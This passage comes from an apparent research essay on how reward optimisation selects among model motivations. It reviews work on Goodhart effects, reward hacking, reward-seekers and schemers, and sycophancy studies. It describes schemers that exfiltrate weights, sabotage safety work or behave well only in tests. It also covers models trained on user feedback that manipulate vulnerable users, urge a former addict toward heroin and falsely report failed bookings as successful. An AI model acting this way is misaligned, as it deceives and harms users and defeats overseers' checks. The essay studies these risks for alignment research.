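Dependence can also make selection harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example of the strong form in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst answers. Average quality is 1 before selection. With one choice of parameters, it falls to about 0.0001 among answers scoring above 100, and it approaches 0, its minimum, as the threshold rises.

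### What this means for the KL penalty

With the always-noisy grader, the target distribution at optimisation pressure β has average quality β and average error 4β, so quality keeps rising with pressure. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if quality V and error X are independent and light-tailed, and V is unbounded, average quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

If the score is heavy-tailed under the base model, the average of e^(βr) is infinite at every β above zero, so the target distribution does not exist. A model can then reach a very high average score with almost no KL divergence from the base model. For example, if scores exceed t with probability 1/t³ under the base model, outputs that score above a million have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to one in ten thousand increases the average score by at least 100, but the KL divergence is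 only about 0.003 nats. The other outputs still have 99.99% of the probability and keep their old proportions, so true quality hardly changes.

The KL divergence stays small despite this change because it grows only with the logarithm of how much likelier an output has become. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the chi-squared divergence instead, which grows with the ratio itself and is about 10¹⁰ in the example. They prove that if the score correlates with true reward under the base policy, a suitable chi-squared penalty guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty also stops the model from moving far towards anything the base model rarely does, including excellent work.

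Kwa and colleagues show that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn very high reward while staying close to the base model and giving no better answers. They don't show that training finds such policies. A bounded reward rules them out, but wrong answers can still pass. If one answer in a thousand is correct, and a pass/fail grader accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the answers that pass are correct.

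The evidence so far points to light tails in real reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But their search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

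### Luck in the environment

An agent can also score well because of luck in its environment. The clearest evidence comes from decision transformers, which learn from recorded episodes to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward the episode went on to earn. To get good behaviour, a user asks for actions associated with a high reward.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a gambling game to show how imitating high-reward episodes can fail. The recorded player chooses equally often among three actions: a safe one that always pays 1, a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and a gamble that never pays exactly 1. Among the episodes that earned 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the first gamble. A model that imitates these episodes takes that gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, although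 it could earn 1 every time by choosing the safe action. More data does not help, because the selected episodes include the gamble only when it paid 1.

Paster and colleagues prove that such a model reliably reaches a goal only if conditioning on the goal does not change the environment's own probabilities. They therefore group episodes by behaviour and condition on each group's average reward. In the puzzle game 2048, this raised performance from 0.57 to 0.81, where 1 is the maximum. Asking for a moderate reward would not have solved the gambling problem, since the safe action gives a reward of 1.

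A lucky success is evidence about character only if some characters depend on luck more than others. A character that gambles more than the others will be over-represented among outputs whose rewards are too high for careful work to reach. Such a success is then evidence that the character takes risks, not that it is skilled or dishonest.

Lucky scores affect the KL-penalised objective less than they affect selection by result, because the objective uses expected reward. If the same output scores 0 or 1 at random, only its average score enters the target distribution. Best-of-N and fine-tuning on successful episodes keep outputs that scored well, even if they did so by luck. In practice, reinforcement learning falls between the two, because it estimates averages from samples, and a success that occurs once in a thousand samples may appear too few times for the luck to average out.

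### How quality moves as the score rises

Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve in 2022. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the larger model's "gold" score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

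best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The team chose the first formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy models made the decline gentler. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model.

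For a given KL divergence, an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so its effect on quality was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Hubinger and colleagues add that the higher proxy score means the penalised model had learned a different policy from the unpenalised one. The two models could therefore behave differently on new prompts even when their gold scores match.

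Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors would slow the growth of quality but never reverse it, so they can't explain the decline. They attribute the proxy's failures mostly to outputs unlike its training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also think that dependence between error and quality explains the decline, because reward models appear to be light-tailed, although a better search might still find heavy tails.

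A decline is not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible shapes: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline.

The rise and fall still appears in recent training with language-model graders. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on medical questions. A weaker judge scored the answers against a written list of criteria, and every 20 steps a stronger judge also graded answers to a separate set of questions. On these separate questions, the weaker judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped 21.5 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score rise while the other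 fell. The stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the answers also became less varied and more like templates, which suggests that the model had found shortcuts.

A better grader allows more optimisation before high scores become misleading, but this limit rises slowly as the grader improves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. In their theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so optimising beyond the information they contain cannot reliably find better answers. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles the logarithm. The peak gold scores fitted this law closely, though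 for the smallest proxy models the logarithm without the square root fitted about as well.

### Random and predictable error

Suppose a grader's score r is the answer's quality plus an error X, and X is independent of both the quality and the character who wrote the answer. Every character's average of e^(βr) then contains the same factor, the average of e^(βX). If this factor is finite, it cancels from the posterior odds, so the error makes scores less reliable without favouring any character.

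A grader's errors do not average out when they depend on a feature of the answer. They favour answers with that feature, even if nobody intended to exploit the grader. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case, reported by Wahi, in which a change to a prompt raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking wording, but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

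Whether such an error favours a habit or a model of the grader depends on how much the error varies between prompts. If a grader always adds 0.2 for length, a long-winded character does as well as one who has studied the grader. But the grader might instead add 0.2 to long answers on half the prompts and to short answers on the other half, in a pattern predictable from the prompts. The long-winded character would then get the bonus half the time, while a character who can predict the grader would get it every time. At β = 20, each prompt on which the long-winded character misses the bonus multiplies the odds in favour of the predictor by e⁴, or about 55. If the pattern were impossible to predict, the two would do equally well on average.

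## Why might a reward-seeker beat a sincere helper, and why might it not?

If a grader makes predictable errors, a character who can predict them has an advantage, whatever its reason for predicting them. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a helpfulness reward that does not distinguish a helpful AI from one that pretends to be helpful. That reward is also consistent with the condition "the following text is helpful" alone, which doesn't specify who wrote the text. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) adds that reward constrains motives even less than it constrains actions, because many motives can lead to the same high-scoring action.

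Scores can favor a reward-seeker over a sincere helper only when the two would write different answers and the grader prefers the reward-seeker's. In other cases, the outcome depends on how common each character was to begin with and on how the network learns.

### Which motivations fit a high score?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a method for predicting which motivations reward would favour. It describes a model in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations in the network that influence what the model does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions, so a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes earns reward.

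They draw the causes as a graph. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions affect both, and the reward determines how much influence the pattern still has when the developer deploys the model. That influence has further consequences, such as long-term power. To assess a motivation, we find what it aims at on the graph and ask whether pursuing that aim would also raise influence in deployment. For example, an agent might want to increase the reward figure in a log file. If the best available method is to pass the tests, this motivation survives training. If the agent can edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, editing it does not increase the motivation's influence.

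Three families of motivation do as well as possible on this graph. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment or something that closely causes it. The reward-seeker is the standard case. Schemers want something that influence would bring them, so they pursue reward as a means. Kludges combine narrower motivations, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the reward model in another, that together produce high reward.

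Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) divides the first family further. One type wants a high reward for the whole training episode. Another wants a high return on its current action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and isn't discounted, these two types behave identically and training cannot separate them. A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the model doing the work after release, even if that means less reward now. To tell it from an ordinary reward-seeker, developers could honestly offer a model high reward for behaviour that would lead them to withdraw the model, an offer the reward-seeker should accept and the influence-seeker should decline.

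Schemers may fall slightly short of the maximum because they have reasons to risk their place in deployment, such as by copying their weights elsewhere or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. They may also mistake a trap for a real opportunity.

Kludges have trouble with novelty. In an unfamiliar environment, a kludge has no habit that fits, whereas a reward-seeker can work out what would score well. Each time this happens, training strengthens the general motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorising texts. A small example from Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, helps to show when generality wins. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as checked answers to mathematics problems. Liu gives three strategies these chances of solving three problems:

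| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

If the network uses one set of weights over strategies for every problem, C wins because it has the best average, although a specialist beats it on two of the three problems. If the network can choose a strategy separately for each problem, it can use A on the first and B on the second. Liu's strategies are ways of solving problems, but the same arithmetic applies to characters. A general reward-seeker has an advantage over a kludge when the network must share one motivation across tasks, but it loses much of that advantage when the network can easily tell the tasks apart. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that developers may use so few kinds of grader that one narrow motivation for each would be enough.

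### How far behind is the sincere helper?

None of the three families includes the character developers intend. A character who only wants the code to work will pass the correct tests, but one who also passes the faulty tests and flatters the reward model can score higher. If disobeying an instruction ever gets more reward than following it, training pushes against instruction-following. Mallen and Shlegeris expect this problem to grow as companies train on harder tasks, where intended behaviour is more difficult to reward reliably.

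The sincere helper's disadvantage may be smaller than it looks, because a mostly sincere model could pick up a few bad habits for the faulty cases and keep its main motivation. Training might also change the helper's beliefs instead of its aims. If a sincere helper loses reward for refusing to hard-code the answer to a faulty test, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that the update could teach it that the developers wanted hard-coded answers. *Fitness-Seekers* lists a similar character, an assistant who has come to think that users want whatever earns reward. This misinformed helper scores as well as a reward-seeker on training tasks. It is also plausibly much closer to the assistant the model already plays, which would give it a higher prior. Unlike a reward-seeker, it might stop if a user convinced it that the behaviour was unwelcome.

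Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "implicit priors" for everything other than reward that affects which motivation a model ends up with. The most familiar of these is imitation of human text. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the hacks that would have been rewarded, so their behaviour stays closer to that of the base model. The intended character may also start with an advantage because developers describe it at length and human writing contains many examples of it.

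Simplicity could favour reward-seekers and schemers, since one goal that works everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a bundle of habits. Speed favours reward-seekers over schemers, because reward-seekers can skip reasoning that reward will serve some later goal, and it favours habits even more. A counting argument favours schemers, because a vast number of long-term goals would all motivate scheming, while few goals amount to wanting reward. This seems weak evidence for a language model, since the base model does not play characters in proportion to the number of possible goals behind them. A base model trained on millions of descriptions of helpful people and far fewer of paperclip maximisers starts with very different probabilities of playing each.

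A schemer needs some machinery for deciding when to stop pursuing reward. If that machinery never affects behaviour in training, it may decay and leave a plain reward-seeker. A reward-seeker could give way to a sincere helper for the same reason. Its willingness to abandon the task for the score matters only when the two conflict. If the grader has few flaws, they rarely conflict, and a simpler wish to do the task would produce the same behaviour in nearly all of training.

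Mallen and Shlegeris compare the scheme to Bayesian inference and say that predictions should be "sampled from the posterior" rather than based on the largest update. Suppose a sincere helper starts with a weight of 0.9 and a reward-seeker with 0.001, and that reward multiplies the reward-seeker's odds by 100. The reward-seeker gets the larger update but ends with only about 10% of the weight. The analogy is limited because some of these priors weaken as training continues and others don't. Heavy optimisation can overwhelm imitation of human text, but it also gives unused machinery more time to decay.

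### Earning reward without thinking about it

Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that trained systems do not optimise for reward. On this view, reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Mallen and Shlegeris use an example from Turner in which a robot's network contains a circuit that recognises nearby trash and triggers a grabbing motion. When the robot picks up trash, reward strengthens this circuit, but it can't strengthen thoughts about reward if none took part in the decision.

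Turner also rejects the inference that because training selects for high reward, the trained system will want reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main goal. If reward always comes with some other event, such as trash landing in a bin, training selects equally strongly for wanting that event. *Physics of RL* (2026), a post that models how reward-seeking could spread, accepts that selecting for reward need not produce a desire for it. In the extreme case, a model could memorise a table of good actions for every training environment without representing reward at all.

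According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objects that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The two claims can both be true, because an algorithm designed to find the policy with the highest expected reward may still produce a network that has no goal referring to reward.

One part of Turner's argument applies less well to language models. A robot that starts from random weights has no concept of reward when training begins, so other motivations form first. A language model has already learned about reward, graders and reward-seeking AI systems from text. If it reasons about the grader early in training and then scores well, reinforcement can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now accepts this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training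 to produce it.

Turner's argument shows that many characters can match a reward-seeker on tasks where doing the work and earning the reward coincide. It is much less reassuring about tasks where the two differ in a new way each time. On those tasks, a habit such as "hard-code this kind of test" helps only with the flaw that produced it, whereas thinking about the grader can also help with the next flaw. Turner acknowledged in the original essay that, when training covers a broad range of tasks, many kinds of task might reinforce thoughts about reward while only one kind reinforces each local skill. Turner added that the same training also selects for just doing the rewarded activities.

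### Can training find a character that the base model almost never plays?

The target distribution reweights every possible output, even those the base model would produce once in a billion samples, but in actual training the model learns only from the outputs it samples. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

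Suppose the base model plays an evaluator-modeller in one output out of a hundred, and that this character passes a hard test half the time, while no other character can pass it. About 4% of groups of eight answers will then contain one of its successes, which is often enough for training to reinforce it. If the base model plays the character only once in a million outputs, about one group in 250,000 will contain a success, so a run with a million groups would include about four such groups.

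Rare characters can also miss out when other answers pass. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update changes the model without including any example of a given rare kind of correct answer. Let μ be the share of outputs that pass, τ the share that pass and belong to the rare kind, and N the group size. The probability is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

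The first term is the chance that none of the samples is of the rare kind. The other two remove the cases in which all the answers pass or all fail, since those produce no update. If half of all outputs pass and one in a thousand is a rare success, the results are:

| Answers per group | Chance of an update that misses the rare kind |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

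Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare kind. Groups of the size that developers can afford usually produce an update but often miss the rare kind. Plyusov and colleagues also show that the total probability of a correct answer can rise while the probability of correct answers outside the sample falls, because some of the probability that sampled answers gain comes from those unsampled ones. In a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, intermediate group sizes concentrated the probability on the fewest correct answers. Giving less weight to prompts that the model already answers well reduced the problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, this change raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3% on average.

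All of this protects a common sincere helper from a rare competitor that does no better on pass/fail tasks. The protection is weaker on tasks that only the competitor passes, because a single success in a group of failures gets a large positive update.

Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can go beyond what the base model already contains. Trained models tend to solve more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but in several studies the base models overtake them when both get many attempts. Plyusov and colleagues note that other studies found that models solved a wider range of problems after longer or more carefully scaled training. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, any update that raises first-attempt success must lower success on some problem. The proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it does not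 cover training that produces a new one. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* leaves open whether very heavy reinforcement learning could produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from any character. Networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman skills from reward, with no human examples to imitate.

A small change can also be enough to make a rare character more common. *The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that on hard problems a model often keeps sampling one dominant strategy even though it could use others. Prompting models to try particular strategies, and directing samples towards the most informative prompts, improved reasoning across Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Similarly, a prompt that explains how the grader works might accidentally make evaluator-modelling more common if it made a model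 more likely to reason about its score.

### Why an early lead matters

Even after training finds a rare character, its growth depends on the learning rule. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a mixture of fixed characters in which training changes only the weights. Each weight w_i is proportional to e^(η_i), and plain gradient ascent on expected reward gives

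rate of change of η_i = w_i · (r_i − R̄)

where r_i is the character's average reward and R̄ is the average for the whole mixture. The factor w_i appears because the algorithm learns about a character only when it samples that character. They prove that every character with less than the highest average reward eventually vanishes. But among characters that tie for the highest, the one that starts ahead extends its lead.

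Under the KL-penalised target, by contrast, characters that earn equal reward would keep their original odds. The growing lead helps a sincere helper who starts out more common than a schemer. But if the base model has already learned to reason about graders more often than about users' needs, the growing lead helps the schemer instead.

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it to answer half the time as "Alice" and half as "Bob". Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt had label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers under label A only. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time, although the reward didn't depend on the name. On the same questions, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. The result shows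 that reward can select a whole character when the network contains one, but the researchers built these characters to be distinct and named, and natural training data may not produce characters with such clean boundaries.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) applies the same mathematics to honest work and reward hacking. A faithful attempt earns 0.8 on average because the model can do only 80% of the tasks, while a hack always earns 1. If both start equally likely, the model settles on the hack. If the hack starts rare, the model first learns to do the work honestly and its average reward levels off near 0.8, but with enough further training it still switches to the hack. When Geodesic simulated learning from small samples, some runs that were expected to learn honest work learned the hack early and kept using it.

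The length of the honest phase depends heavily on the learning rule. Under plain gradient ascent, a character that starts ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as long to become common, because its growth rate is proportional to its own share. Under the KL-penalised target, the pressure needed to promote a rare character grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Liu proves that the same logarithmic relationship holds for natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for how sensitive the output distribution is to each parameter. It multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success and τ measures training time. In Liu's tests, GRPO stayed very close to this pattern. Both results assume that training samples a character often enough to estimate its average reward. If a character almost never appears, its growth is probably closer to that under plain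 gradient ascent, and rarity then protects the sincere helper more than the target distribution implies.

Geodesic also models two motivations that produce identical behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Their starting proportions determine which one dominates. The training curves look the same in every case, so a developer who watches only the reward would not know which motivation dominates.

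### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL* asks whether variety in training could make up for a low starting probability. It classifies each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or not. In environment i, let p_i be the probability of reward-seeking, s_i the average reward when the model does it, and ℓ_i the average reward when it doesn't. Expected reward is then

R_i = p_i · s_i + (1 − p_i) · ℓ_i

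The post calls s_i the reward-seeking skill and ℓ_i the local skill. "Reward-seeking" here includes any habitual reasoning about how to earn reward, even when reward is a means to something else, so the model applies to evaluator-modellers generally and to schemers.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win in two ways. There may be a skill gap, where the reward-seeking skill s starts above the local skill ℓ, and ℓ improves too slowly to catch up in time. Or the two may start level while s improves much faster, an advantage the post calls learnability. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) gives a reason to expect high learnability: a character who already wants reward mainly has to find out what earns it, and can then reason about how to get it.

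With many environments, the outcome also depends on a third quantity, how much learning in one transfers to the others. If learning to think about the grader on a coding task also makes the model think about the grader on a medical question, every environment strengthens the same tendency. Local skills may barely transfer, since learning to fix a parser teaches little about diagnosis. The post defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. This number rises as the starting probability falls, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales.

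A simplified calculation shows where such a line could come from. Write p as 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and train z by plain gradient ascent. In one environment,

rate of change of z = p · (1 − p) · (s − ℓ)

While p is small, this makes 1/p fall at a rate of about s − ℓ. If N environments push on the same z, it falls N times as fast. Let G be the skill gap summed over time until the local skill catches up. Reward-seeking takes off if N · G is greater than the starting value of 1/p. With G = 10, a starting probability of 1% requires about 10 environments, 0.1% requires 100 and 0.01% requires 1,000. If reward multiplied the odds exponentially, as in Liu's model, the required number would only double between 1% and 0.01%. Under both rules, diversity should help reward-seeking, but the amount needed differs enormously.

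The post also reports simulations of environments that varied in their starting skills and learning speeds, with more transfer between similar ones. The pattern persisted as long as reward-seeking had a higher skill on average and transferred no worse than the local skills did. The model also assumes that reward-seeking and local skill can both reach perfect reward, that each improves in proportion to how often it is used, that transfers add up, and that training covers all environments at once. It treats reward-seeking as a single quantity that is either present or absent in an attempt. Finally, it assumes that improving at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve the reward-seeking skill, or vice versa, which the post calls unrealistic.

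One commenter objected that the post's model ignores the resources a network needs to learn skills. If reward-seeking generalises well, it should win whatever its starting probability, because a network can learn it once instead of learning a separate skill for every environment. But if reward-seeking relies on the local skill in each environment, the network has to learn it on top of those skills, and would do better to improve the skills instead. A footnote in the post suggests the opposite effect, that reward-seeking should spread more easily if local skill also helps the reward-seeker.

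A reward-seeker can beat a sincere helper or lose to one, depending on what thinking about the grader adds. A reward-seeker still has to know how to fix the parser, so suppose its skill s equals the local skill ℓ, plus a bonus b for spotting flaws in the grader, minus a loss c from the extra reasoning. The gap s − ℓ then stays at b − c, however good the local skill becomes. If b is larger than c, reward-seeking wins in the end, and more diverse environments only make it win sooner. If c is larger, reward-seeking loses, and adding more environments of the same kind makes it lose faster. A grader with few exploitable flaws would lower b, and a penalty on long reasoning would raise c. The post excludes such penalties when it claims that reward always favours reward-seeking, but developers sometimes use them.

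The commenter who raised the point about skill also noted that reward-seeking is not the only thing that generalises. Arithmetic has nothing to do with graders but transfers across many tasks, as do reading instructions carefully and checking one's own work. Diverse training might therefore strengthen a sincere helper with these general skills as much as it strengthens a reward-seeker. The toy model leaves out such a helper because it gives every attempt that isn't reward-seeking a skill specific to one environment. Varied environments favour the reward-seeker over this helper only if their graders also have varied flaws.

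The post proposes testing its predictions on small language models. The experiment would create a known skill gap, raise the starting rate of reward-seeking through fine-tuning, and then train the models on either one environment or many. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should take over from a lower starting rate in models trained on more environments.

### Selection beyond the reward

Developers test models before release and retrain those that behave badly, so reward alone does not decide which model people end up using. If this testing counts as part of the selection, a strict reward-seeker is no longer among the fittest characters, because an honest offer of reward for bad behaviour can expose it. A sincere helper should do well because it has nothing to hide. An influence-seeker or a competent schemer might also do well, since both have a reason to behave well in tests. If developers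 repeatedly train against whatever their tests detect, they may remove the visible reward-seekers and keep the ones that recognise a test.

The order of events in training can matter too. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that tries a hack early in training, receives a penalty and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward. If selection depended only on final scores, we would expect the model to learn the subtler hack. They find this path dependence somewhat plausible and accept that it would make their approach much less useful.

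In a comment on the post, Oliver Habryka pointed out a larger omission. The model leaves out reflection, in which an AI system thinks about its own goals and revises them. Mallen later agreed that reflection might be the main influence on the motivations of advanced systems. Redwood Research doubts that fitness-seekers would keep their goals through reflection. Ideas like "reward on this episode" have no clear meaning in many situations outside training, and a system that cares only about the current reward has little reason to make sure that future versions care about it too. A system with even a weak long-term goal has a reason to preserve that goal, so it could come to dominate after training ends.

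## Does selection for reward make models sycophantic?

Sycophancy is easier to test than reward-seeking, because a researcher can add a mistaken belief to a question and see whether the model agrees. Public reward models score responses that agree with the mistake above responses that correct it on a large minority of prompts. But studies of open models found that much of the tendency to agree is present before reward training begins.

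### How often does agreement score higher?

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In one version, the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

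These reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across benchmarks and reward models, and slightly larger when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

The team then tested whether this gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher and ran best-of-N on each group with a different model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. This is unsurprising, because best-of-N selects for the same score used to divide the prompts, but it isn't circular, because the gap was measured on another model's answers. A version of the model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic across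 all the prompts than the version without it.

The researchers asked for equal numbers of agreeing and correcting answers, so the experiment measures which answers reward models score higher, not what a model would write without those instructions. The reward models also scored answers rather than characters, and the same network wrote both sets, so a high score for agreement does not show that a sycophantic character would gain weight. Best-of-N can't show this either, because it leaves the network unchanged, so choosing an agreeable answer to one question has no effect on the answer to the next.

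### How raters' preferences enter the reward

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A rater sees two answers and picks the better one, and the reward model learns scores that predict these choices. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first answer. Shapira and colleagues use this to define a measure of rater bias for each prompt x:

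B(x) = average of log( P(a beats c) / P(c beats a) )

The base model generates both a, an agreeing answer, and c, a correcting one. P is the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. B(x) is called the mixed-pair bias statistic because it uses only pairs with one answer of each kind. If the reward model has unlimited data and can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones if and only if B(x) is positive.

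Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn less reward on average than correction. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time over nine out of ten corrections, but the tenth correction is so clear that they prefer it to agreement 99% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds of preferring agreement is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections the higher average score.

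The bias is towards whatever the user believes. Raters who favour agreement may reward one answer for a user on the left and the opposite answer for a user on the right, so balancing the political views in the data would not remove it. Shapira and colleagues suggest two causes. Raters may like answers that feel supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the user's misconception and mistake the correction for an error. They conjecture that if the second cause matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. This would be easy to test by giving the same answers to independent raters.

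### Learning which users to flatter

User feedback is an extreme case of prompt-writers rating the answers they receive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an already safety-trained open model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, Llama held a batch of conversations, and the training algorithm used the best-rated ones as positive examples and the worst-rated ones as negative examples.

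The four settings were talk about personal problems, advice on risky decisions, political questions, and travel or restaurant bookings in which the booking tool always failed. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged a former addict to take heroin before a stressful evening at work and said that failed bookings had succeeded.

For the conversations about personal problems, the team then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful validation. The other 98% preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes on the user's personality. After training, the model gave harmful answers to the gameable users and behaved normally with everyone else. In one example, a chef called Mateo writes that he has been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes describe him as independent, the model praises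 him for facing the problem and offers to help him find its causes, but when they describe him as gullible, it calls his staff and family weak and tells him to assert his dominance.

The target distribution predicts this result. The notes are part of the prompt, so the best policy flatters the 2% of users who are gameable and is honest with the rest. In further tests where half of the users were gameable, models could also learn to distinguish the two groups by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in the first message, or by the user's reply on the second turn, though less accurately in some of these tests.

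A model that uses a representation of the user to choose its answers fits the definition of an evaluator-modeller, but a simple association between words like "gullible" and an indulgent tone could produce the same behaviour. The private reasoning that Williams and colleagues elicited from the models doesn't settle which explanation is right. Some of it was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified the rewarded answer as good for the user, which they call motivated reasoning.

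When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about reservations and instead learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests failed to detect much of the damage. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks were often about the same as before training, even when all the users had been gameable, and the differences disappeared when only 2% were.

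The simulated users followed prompts that specified what they liked, so the study shows what a model learns from such users but doesn't measure how common they are.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI had trained the update with a reward that included user ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

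The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Adding a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose that, on average, the primary reward is 0.3 higher for correcting the user than for agreeing, while user ratings are 0.5 higher for agreeing. If the total reward is the primary reward plus w times the ratings, agreeing gets the higher total reward once w exceeds 0.6. Under a weak penalty, a small change in w around 0.6 could greatly change the model's behaviour.

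The pre-release checks had the same weakness as the reward. Most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it. This account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes, which included more use of memory and fresher data. The episode is still the best-documented case of a change in reward coinciding with a change in a deployed model's manner.

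### Was the tendency there before reward training?

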